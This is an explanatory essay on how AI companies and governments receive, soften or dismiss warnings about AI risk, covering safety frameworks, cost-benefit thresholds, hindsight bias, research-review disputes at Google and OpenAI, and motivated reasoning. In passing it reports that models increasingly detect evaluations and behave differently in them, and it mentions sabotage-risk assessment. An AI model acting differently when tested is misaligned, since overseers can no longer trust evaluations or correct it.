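# How AI companies and governments handle unwelcome forecasts about AI

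## What counts as an unwelcome forecast, and when ignoring one is a mistake

An unwelcome forecast is a prediction that, if it came true, would make its recipient lose money, time or standing, or give up a valued plan. In artificial intelligence (AI), the recipient is usually a company that builds AI models or a government that regulates, buys or promotes them. The prediction is usually about what a model will be able to do, or what somebody could do with it. Many unwelcome forecasts are also warnings. A warning is a forecast, test result or report indicating that harm is likely enough to justify an expensive or disruptive change of course, such as delaying a release or spending heavily on security. But a forecast can be unwelcome without being a warning. A prediction that AI progress will stall would be very unwelcome to a firm that has borrowed to build data centres, but it doesn't warn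 of any danger to the public.

When a predicted harm is large, a probability well under one percent may be enough to justify action. A warning may therefore have deserved a response even if the harm never happened.

Most warnings about AI start or end up inside a frontier AI company, a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that develops the most capable general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the act in *California SB 53 September 2025*.

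### Kinds of warning and who receives them

Capability forecasts come earliest and are the vaguest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a synthesis that more than 30 governments and international organisations helped to guide. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. A minister can do little with a range that wide except prepare for several futures.

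A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a pathogen. The company's own staff normally see the result first. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra had. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one, because models increasingly detect tests and behave differently in them. Bengio and colleagues also point out that finding no danger in a test does not show that the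 danger is low.

The public learns of such tests mainly from the system card, the document in which a company reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a model.

A risk assessment goes further than a test because it estimates how much danger remains, given what the model can do, the safeguards around it and the ways people might misuse it. Companies write these assessments themselves and sometimes invite outsiders to check them. In March 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every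 three months.

The least formal kind of unwelcome forecast is a staff report, in which an employee tells a manager, a director or an official that a test was too easy or that a safeguard does not work. Senate Bill 53 protects employees who make such reports to superiors or to state or federal authorities, but only if their work concerns serious safety incidents. It also requires an anonymous reporting channel whose contents reach officers and directors at least once a quarter.

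Companies have tried to decide in advance how to respond to some of these warnings. They do this in safety frameworks, which are published rules on which test results require which safeguards, delays or halts. A threshold is the level of capability or risk that triggers a response. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies with frameworks. Nine define capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to tests thorough enough to draw out a model's full abilities, and without such tests a company may not notice that a model has reached a threshold.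 Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The stages of a warning and its outcomes

Between the first worrying observation and a decision lie five stages, and a warning can fail at any of them.

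| Stage | What has to happen | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Made | A forecaster, tester or employee finds a danger and states it | Nobody runs the test that would have found it |
| Passed on | The message reaches someone who can change the plan | A summary leaves out the number that mattered |
| Believed | Decision makers accept it as roughly true | They ask for more proof than they would of good news |
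| Classified | They place it in a category that carries consequences | They judge the result to be just under the threshold |
| Decided on | Someone chooses whether to pay the cost of acting | A launch date outweighs the danger |

Outsiders usually see the warning and the final decision, but not what happened in between. If a company releases a model after a worrying test, its leaders may never have heard of the result, may have doubted it, may have classified it as something harmless, or may have fully understood it and gone ahead. These cases look the same from outside but need different remedies, since better reporting lines, for example, won't help if the leaders already knew.

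Recipients of a warning can respond in four ways. They may act on it. They may dilute it, accepting it in words while weakening what it requires, for instance by promising a safeguard and then narrowing the cases it covers. They may absorb it, meaning they log it, thank its author, and perhaps discuss it at length, but change nothing. Or they may ignore it outright. Only the first is a full response, but the other three are not always mistakes.

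### When acting pays

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when to warn. If protection costs C, and without it a loss L will occur with probability p, then protection pays when p is greater than C/L. The rule assumes that protection works completely, which few AI safeguards do, so it needs one more term: e, the share of the expected harm that acting prevents. Doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting costs C plus the harm that still gets through, p × (1 − e) × L. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when

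p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (e × L).

Suppose a company could halve the expected harm from a model by spending $50 million to delay it and strengthen its safeguards, and the harm would come to $20 billion if it happened. The spending is justified if the chance of harm is at least 0.5%, or one in 200. That threshold is the $50 million cost divided by $10 billion, which is half of the potential harm.

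Now suppose the company would bear only 5% of the loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, and strangers would bear the rest. The company would lose $1 billion, and acting would halve its expected loss, so its threshold for acting rises to 10%. At any probability between 0.5% and 10%, acting is worth the cost to society but not to the company. At 5%, for example, acting would cost $50 million and reduce society's expected loss by $500 million, but the company's by only $25 million.

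A company can therefore fully believe a 5% warning, reason correctly, and still release the model. Training its managers in better judgment would not change the decision, but liability, a regulator, or directors who count other people's losses might. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an ordinary market failure that competition makes worse, because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Fines can correct this only if they are large. Senate Bill 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer breaks its own framework. In the example, one certain fine of that size would lower the company's threshold from 10% to 9.8%.

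The inputs are open to dispute, especially e. If a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, one company's restraint prevents little harm. With e at 0.1, society's threshold rises to 2.5% and the company's to 50%. Some companies therefore define tolerable risk by how much their model adds to the danger that existing models already pose. That argument is sound if the rival's model exists and is as dangerous as the company supposes, but every company in a race can make it at once, and then none of them stops. The cost C is also debatable, because it should include what users lose when a useful model is delayed.

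Safety frameworks rarely give a value for p, the probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues note that, unlike risk rules in aviation or nuclear power, these frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, so they have to use a capability level instead. The missing estimate matters less when the threshold for acting is low, because experts who cannot agree whether a risk is 2% or 20% still agree that it is above 0.5%. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while acting late can leave people exposed. Under the rule, waiting makes sense if better evidence is likely to arrive before the harm does and could change the choice.

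Under this rule, a company that puts the risk at 0.1% on good evidence, and takes the whole $20 billion into account, is also right to proceed, even if the outcome is bad.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is acting on a warning when no harm was coming, and a miss is failing to act when it was. Anyone who follows the rule for large harms will have many false alarms. Suppose there are 200 unrelated warnings, each with a 2% chance of harm, at the costs above. If nobody acts, four harms follow on average, for a loss of $80 billion. Acting every time costs $10 billion and prevents $40 billion of that loss. The policy therefore saves $30 billion on net, even though no harm was coming in about 196 of the 200 cases. Its successes are also hard to tell from its false alarms, since nothing happens in either case, and this further hurts its reputation.

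Roulston and Smith make the same point with Aesop's shepherd boy in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004). They put the cost of the villagers' response at $60 (six people for an hour at $10 each) and the likely loss at $600 (three sheep at $200 each). The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, and up to 90% of his cries could be false without any fault on his part. The villagers stopped responding at a false-alarm rate of about 67%, which was a mistake on these figures.

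Real audiences do tire of false alarms, however, and a forecaster might reasonably allow for that. Roulston and Smith model an audience that complies less often when the threshold for warnings is lower. In their simplest version, where acting costs little and forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. But an AI tester who forecasts rare catastrophes would gain little by keeping quiet until almost sure. When confident forecasts are very uncommon and the audience is impatient, raising the threshold in the same model cuts the expected cost by less than 5%, because the near-certain warnings that such an audience would heed hardly ever come. Roulston and Smith also acknowledge that the link they assume between false alarms and compliance is a guess. They prefer that forecasters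 state the probability and leave the decision to whoever would bear the consequences.

### Hindsight and the missing record

People who review an old warning usually know what happened afterward, and this changes how probable the outcome seems to have been. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome had happened, so three of the four were told something false. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an outcome had happened rated it as more probable than students who were told no outcome, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

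Being told the outcome also changed how relevant students found the evidence. Those who read of a British victory rated the relevance of British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who read of a Gurkha victory. Asking people to disregard the outcome barely helped. The average shift was still 9.2 points when they tried to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and 8.7 when they guessed what uninformed students had answered.

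Later evidence supports the effect but suggests it is modest. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average shift of 0.39 standard deviations. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failures. The successful one had 890 participants and found a larger effect of 0.60. Both failures came with an add-on study of depressive symptoms and may have used the same participants.

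Even a modest hindsight bias matters when the threshold for acting on a risk is low. In Fischhoff's data, telling people that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. If that holds for much rarer events than the ones he used, and the threshold is 0.5%, a later inquiry will see a 0.4% risk that society was right to accept as a 0.8% risk that somebody should have acted on. Fischhoff had a real inquiry in mind, and *Hindsight bias* credits the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter, who wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", traced how the naval commander came to be blamed for missing signals that had been buried in noise.

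Selection would mislead even a reviewer with a perfect memory. People remember the warnings before Pearl Harbor, or before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, because disaster followed. They tend to forget warnings that officials rightly dismissed. Two agencies could each have five disasters on record, each preceded by a warning that managers dismissed, even though one agency dismissed ten warnings in all and the other 10,000. Their lists of disasters would look the same, but dismissal would have ended badly half the time at the first agency and once in 2,000 times at the second. At the costs in the earlier example, the second agency's habit of dismissing warnings would be sound. A list of disasters can show the stages by which organizations go wrong, but not how often they do, because it leaves out the warnings that came to nothing.

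System cards provide a small part of that count, since companies also publish them for models that went on to do no harm. But the cards leave out most internal disputes, and companies choose much of what goes in them. California's Senate Bill 53 keeps individual staff reports out of the state's public records, but from January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymized yearly totals, including reports that were not followed by a disaster.

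## How warnings are softened or withheld before decision makers see them

Many warnings leave no record because the person who saw the danger kept quiet, or described it more mildly than they would have in private. This often makes sense for that person, because if they warn of a 2% risk, the event usually won't happen, and they may take the blame for what the precautions cost.

### The personal cost of warning

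*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) tested this fear in ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend a $10 billion vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions. Half learned that their names would be public and half that they would stay anonymous. Both groups heard that decision makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 5.25 among the anonymous participants and 4.56 among the named ones. Worry about blame averaged 2.90 in the anonymous group and 4.12 in the named group.

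Under the rule for when acting is worthwhile, that vaccine is worth buying if the virus would do more than $200 billion of harm. Even if the virus killed only two million people, the vaccine would be worth buying for anyone who valued each life at more than $100,000. Participants who held back when speaking under their own names were therefore withholding a warning that society would have wanted.

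Another of the studies, with 539 Americans, compared two storms with nearly the same expected death toll, one with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people and the other with a 99% chance of killing one million. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously about the unlikely storm (3.67 against 3.24). When 498 elected local officials imagined writing a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue, they also preferred anonymity more strongly for the unlikely loss, though by only 0.27 points on a five-point scale. Caviola and colleagues also asked 500 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences to imagine warning about two AI risks of equal importance. Their worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for an unlikely but severe risk and 2.96 for a likely but moderate one.

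These studies all used imagined situations, and what people say about a hypothetical virus may not predict what an engineer does two days before a launch. The less likely harm was also the larger one in each comparison, so the results can't separate fear of being wrong from fear of sounding apocalyptic. The AI researchers reported worrying about criticism, but that doesn't show they would stay silent. Even the named participants in the virus study leaned towards warning on average. Publicity seems to make people somewhat less willing to warn, which matters most when only one or two people have seen the evidence.

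The fear has a basis. In a study by Caviola and colleagues, judges and lawyers considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the harm had not followed. In an online experiment, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel found that people who had used a forecasting system prone to false alarms invested less in protection when it next issued a warning. It is less clear whether careful wording can protect the person who warns. In *Crying wolf*, people trusted a mistaken warner more if the warner had said that the harm was unlikely but worth preparing for. But Collins and Hahn (2019) concluded in *We might be wrong* that hedging doesn't protect a speaker's reputation.

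Someone whose warning succeeds may never get credit for it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an analysis of the legal attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, considers a particle physicist with private doubts about the machine's safety. Voicing those doubts might have hurt the physicist's career even if the warning failed, and if it worked, colleagues would have blamed the physicist for ruining the field's best opportunity in a generation, with no experiment to show who was right. This is an argument about incentives, and the paper gives no evidence that any such physicist existed. An AI tester who persuades a company to cancel a model would be in the same position.

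Participants in *Crying wolf* were more willing to warn of a danger when others could check it for themselves, as with an asteroid visible in the sky, or when somebody else had already warned of it. A failed capability evaluation therefore probably reaches decision makers more often than a forecast of what next year's model will do, and the first person to raise a new concern takes a greater risk than those who raise it later.

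### Bad news inside an organization

People hold back bad news even when nobody could blame them for it. In a 1970 experiment by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, volunteers learned that a fellow participant should phone home to hear either good or bad news. Volunteers passed on the whole message more often when the news was good. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum" about undesirable messages.

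Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that such reluctance can become collective. Managers who dislike criticism, or who assume that employees are mostly self-interested, tend to centralize decisions and ask for little feedback. Employees conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless, and newcomers learn this from them. Morrison and Milliken offered a theory without new data, but cancer-ward staff gave both reasons for staying silent in the interviews behind *Trade-offs between voice and silence*. A third of them feared consequences, mainly angry reactions, a reputation for being difficult, or damage to good working relationships. Several had raised concerns before, seen nothing change and given up. One interviewee instead said nothing about an infection risk because they judged the patient well enough for an infection not to be dangerous.

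In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants could exchange signals with their neighbours in a network before deciding whether to evacuate. They sent safe signals more often than danger signals, and very few people left unless a neighbour had signalled. Some apparently took the absence of signals to mean that they were safe.

How much a lack of warnings should reassure a manager depends on how willing people are to give them. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and a tester would always find the flaw if it existed and never raises a false alarm. If the tester reports nine in ten flaws, hearing nothing lowers the probability of a flaw to 0.2%. If the tester reports only half, the probability is still 1%. A manager who acts when the probability exceeds 0.5% can proceed in the first case and should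 act in the second, but can't tell which case applies without knowing how likely the tester is to report a flaw.

Colleagues can also make it harder to speak up. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public risk assessment, points out that people elsewhere in an organization may resent the attention and money a safety team receives, and so have reason to belittle its members.

### Experts who understate

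Panels of independent scientists may also understate dangers, even though they have no launch date to meet. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), reviewed comparisons between climate projections and what later happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific panel, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The panel's first report had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, but later ones were mostly accurate or too low. Brysse and colleagues attribute this to a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama", in which scientists, who prize restraint and distrust emotion, ask for stronger evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than an undramatic one.

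In January 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying compound over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open that spring. The late winter was warm and no hole formed. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". The chemistry behind the warning was sound. In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, an Arctic hole did open, on a scale comparable with Antarctic holes in some years.

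A panel can also understate a danger by leaving it out. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, satellites and field teams had seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models predicted. The report's authors could not agree on how to forecast this. They published a projected sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a caveat that it assumed the ice would keep flowing at roughly its current rate. Soon afterward, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several of the report's authors still defend their choice as the best one available at the time. But a reader who sees only the range will treat the missing part as zero. An AI risk report can mislead readers in the same way if it leaves out whatever the company doesn't know how to test.

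Brysse and colleagues also find the pattern in debates with no political stakes, so outside attacks can't fully explain it. For example, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too spectacular. But their evidence comes from a few comparisons in one field, and they offer their explanation as one plausible hypothesis among several. Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* describes later work by members of the same team, who found no fraud or manipulation in scientific assessments but found that scientists tend to underestimate how severe threats are and how fast they will arrive.

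*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) extends the worry to AI and proposes checking whether researchers feel able to tell each other and the public honestly what they expect. They may have a reason to hold back that is specific to their field. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of arguments against taking AI risk seriously, includes the suggestion that talking about the danger could lead to funding cuts and regulation for AI research.

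### When alarm pays

Some people gain from sounding an alarm. Climate sceptics have long accused scientists of exaggerating to win attention and grants, a charge that Brysse and colleagues set out to test. In AI, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. The suspicion has some basis. A large company can afford rules that a small rival can't, a warning about a product also advertises its power, and nonprofits that study catastrophes raise money from people who fear them. These are good reasons to check a warning but weak evidence that it is false, especially as the people who deny the danger often have money at stake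 too.

The two pressures also tend to fall on different people. An employee who warns a manager risks their career and gains no audience, while a pundit may lose very little when a prediction fails. A company's leaders could therefore hear too much from pundits and too little from the employees who have seen the test results.

Someone who warns only that a disaster is possible can never be proved wrong. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet proposes scoring warners on their track records instead of mocking every warning that doesn't come true. If someone issues 100 unrelated warnings at 5% each and nothing happens, they have almost certainly been exaggerating, because an honest forecaster would have a record that clean less than 1% of the time. After 20 such warnings the chance is 36%, so a clean record proves little. For warnings at 1%, it takes about 300 before the chance falls to 5%. Scoring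 can expose people who exaggerate everyday risks, but nobody will ever have a long enough record on catastrophes to be judged this way.

### Google's review of research papers

Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (December 2020) reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review for its scientists' papers. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race or gender. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a fuller version of the same story, also lists the oil industry, China, content recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services. According to an internal page quoted in the story, seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal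 issues".

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light, according to internal messages and interviews. For a paper on recommendation systems like the one YouTube uses, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. According to Reuters, the draft raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The published version said such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. Google declined to comment.

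The instruction and the change in wording are on record. It is harder to know whether the draft's concerns were well supported, or how common such edits were, since three cases came to light out of an unknown number of papers.

The story appeared three weeks after the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training text. Managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for agreeing and offered to work out a leaving date if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately. Gebru says she was fired, which TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* treated as an allegation. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told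 staff that the paper left out relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient, and that reviewers had received it one day before the deadline instead of two weeks. Colleagues answered that reviewers often approved papers that came in just as late. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out anyway in March 2021.

All sides agree that Google asked for the paper to be withdrawn, but they disagree about whether it objected to the scholarship or the conclusions. The best evidence would be how reviewers treated other late papers that had similar gaps but were flattering to Google's products.

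### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One was Tom Cunningham, whose METR staff profile confirms that he worked on the team and has since joined METR. According to eWeek's summary of the report, his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Unfavorable findings therefore went up to the executive responsible for making OpenAI's case to politicians.

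OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said that the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji in 2024, and that the team also studied where disruption might arise. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was "an actor in the world" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. Staff could have read this as a request to propose remedies alongside problems, or as a hint not to report them. The published accounts rely largely on unnamed sources and do not identify a specific finding that OpenAI withheld.

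Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 for reasons that only partly match either side's account. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said he wanted more freedom to publish, more independence, and a chance to work on problems across the industry, but he still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. He wrote that OpenAI's prominence and its review of publications from many angles made it hard for him to publish on everything he cared about. Heavy review can keep work from being published even when no one objects to its conclusions. Fortune (2024) reported that as Brundage left, OpenAI disbanded his team, which studied readiness for more advanced AI, and moved its economists elsewhere in the company.

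OpenAI has since published work on jobs. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs, and identifies which face automation, reorganization or growth. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reported shifting demand for freelance work. These publications are evidence against a general ban on the subject, but they can't show whether anyone held back a finding in 2025. OpenAI lists the first on its website under Global Affairs, the department Lehane ran.

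### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though his equity made up most of his family's wealth. The chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and called it an embarrassment. *Vox* then published company documents that contained such terms and had Altman's signature on them. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

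OpenAI has acknowledged the terms, so only what its leaders knew remains in dispute. The effect of the terms is much harder to estimate, because no one can count the warnings that people never gave. The threat could also deter former employees without OpenAI carrying it out, since they had to consider the chance that it might.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with directors and regulators, to tolerate open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many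 AI risks involve no illegal act. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was vital, and already had an anonymous hotline.

A company can make its staff cautious without such contracts. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The company said they had broken rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*. Even if OpenAI was right, colleagues who are unsure what the rules allow may now share less.

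### Self-censorship, editing and structural secrecy

An author may self-censor and leave a worrying finding out of a report, or a manager may cut it or soften its wording before the report reaches an executive. The finding can also be lost without anyone meaning to hide it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger disaster, used the term "structural secrecy" for information lost through an organization's division of labour, as specialists write for other specialists and each layer of management shortens what it receives.

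| Process | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship | Staff give higher risk estimates in anonymous surveys than under their own names | Early drafts contain the warning |
| Editing by managers | Drafts and comments show changes that mostly favour the company | Reviewers cut unsupported good news just as often |
| Structural secrecy | The full warning sits in another team's files, and nobody recalls deciding to leave it out | Bad news drops out much more often than good news of equal importance |

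Comparing how much good and bad news reaches leaders is especially useful. Suppose findings pass through four layers of management and each layer passes on 80% of what it receives. About 41% of both good and bad findings reach the top, so leaders know too little but see a fair sample. If each layer instead passes on 95% of reassuring findings and 80% of worrying ones, about 81% of the reassuring findings reach the top, compared with 41% of the worrying ones. Leaders then see about two reassuring test results for every worrying one, even if the original results were evenly split. Such a gap doesn't prove that anyone was afraid to report bad news, because a launch form with a box for "passed" and no space for doubts would have the same effect.

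Researchers whose managers have softened two of their papers may soften the third themselves or choose another topic. Managers then make fewer edits, which an auditor could mistake for greater openness. Google's rule could have had this effect even sooner, because researchers were supposed to consult lawyers and publicists before starting work. An investigator would therefore need to examine abandoned proposals as well as edited papers. In the OpenAI dispute, a dated list of the projects the company's economists proposed, with the reason each one stopped, would be better evidence than anything either side has made public.

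## How decision makers come to disbelieve bad news

A chief executive can receive a complete, plainly worded warning and still not believe it. Psychologists often explain this as motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion to be true affects how a person looks for and judges evidence. Motivated reasoners sincerely believe the convenient view, so they can defend it to a board or a regulator without lying.

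### From a wish to a belief

The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the experiments then available and proposed how people reason their way to the answers they want. People who only want to be accurate pick the facts and methods that seem best suited to the question. People who want a particular answer also try to be rational, so they try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that favour the answer and combine them into an argument. They feel objective because they don't notice that they would have remembered other facts if they had hoped for the opposite answer. If they can't build a persuasive case, they often accept the bad news.

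Suppose a model does alarmingly well on a test of hacking ability. A manager who hoped to release it next week may recall that the last such test was too easy, that the testers gave the model unusual tools, and that they ran only a few trials. All of this may be true, but the manager would probably not have thought of any of it if the model had done badly.

In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Among men, consumption made no difference. Men and women presumably start with similar beliefs about caffeine, so prior belief can't easily explain the result. In a later experiment, readers with a reason to dislike a caffeine study rated its methods as less sound than other readers did.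 They could still tell its stronger features from its weaker ones, so their wishes affected their judgment only to a limited extent.

Many of the older experiments are less convincing, as Kunda acknowledges. Smokers doubted the US Surgeon General's report on smoking more than non-smokers did, but they may already have honestly thought smoking was less dangerous than non-smokers did. People have good reason to examine a surprising result more closely than an expected one. A company that has run fifty clean tests may reasonably question a bad result on the fifty-first, whatever its managers hope.

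Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people judged more carefully when they expected to justify their conclusions to others, but only if they learned this before seeing the evidence. If directors wait until the test results are in to ask executives for a justification, it may therefore be too late to change how the executives interpret the results.

### When people stop checking

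Hope also affects how long people keep looking. In an experiment that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992, volunteers thought they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Ditto and Lopez told some that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, volunteers hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result.

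Ditto and Lopez also asked volunteers to judge a student's intelligence from a series of mostly unfavorable facts, which they could read one at a time until they had made up their minds. Volunteers who liked the student kept reading in search of something good, while those who disliked the student soon stopped.

Decision makers can wrongly dismiss bad news without misreading any evidence if they recheck alarming results but not reassuring ones. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each run of a test has an independent 80% chance of revealing it. A team that relies on a single run will wrongly clear the model 20% of the time. If the team instead accepts any reassuring run but believes the bad news only after three alarming runs in a row, it will wrongly clear the model 49% of the time.

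Repeating a test that gave bad news can help rule out false alarms. If a harmless model sets off an alarm in 20% of runs, requiring three alarms in a row cuts the false alarm rate to under 1%. Since repeating a surprising test is often sensible, an auditor looking for bias should check whether the team ever repeats tests whose results it likes.

### Judgement for hire

Companies often answer doubts about their objectivity by hiring outside professionals. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether such people can set a client's wishes aside. They gave five deliberately ambiguous accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half were told to imagine that the company under review had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company's auditors approved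 its accounts 29% of the time, and the investor's auditors 21%. The gap is modest, but the two groups differed only in which client they were told to imagine. When the auditors worked out the correct accounting for themselves, the company's auditors again favored the company, though that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The next experiment paid people to be accurate. In groups of four, 112 volunteers played the buyer of a company, the seller, and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of accounting and finance professors. All the agents had read the same information, but sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about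 $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' estimate.

Agents' private estimates did not differ significantly whether they received a flat fee, shared in their client's gains or hoped for future business. In a third experiment, every agent received a flat fee and some never met their client, but sellers' agents still gave estimates about $5 million higher than buyers' agents did.

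These volunteers were playing for a few dollars and had no professional licence to lose, and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect of pay. The bias may not have come from wishful thinking either, since people who have just argued for one side may find its arguments easier to remember. But a flat fee clearly didn't make the agents neutral. An evaluator hired by an AI company to test its model could lean towards the company without noticing, and one working for a campaign group could lean the other way. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, called this "moral seduction", because professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

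### Denial that spreads

Colleagues can correct one person's wishful thinking, unless they have reasons to share it. In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) built a mathematical model in which denial spreads even though nobody pressures anyone and everyone has seen the same bad news.

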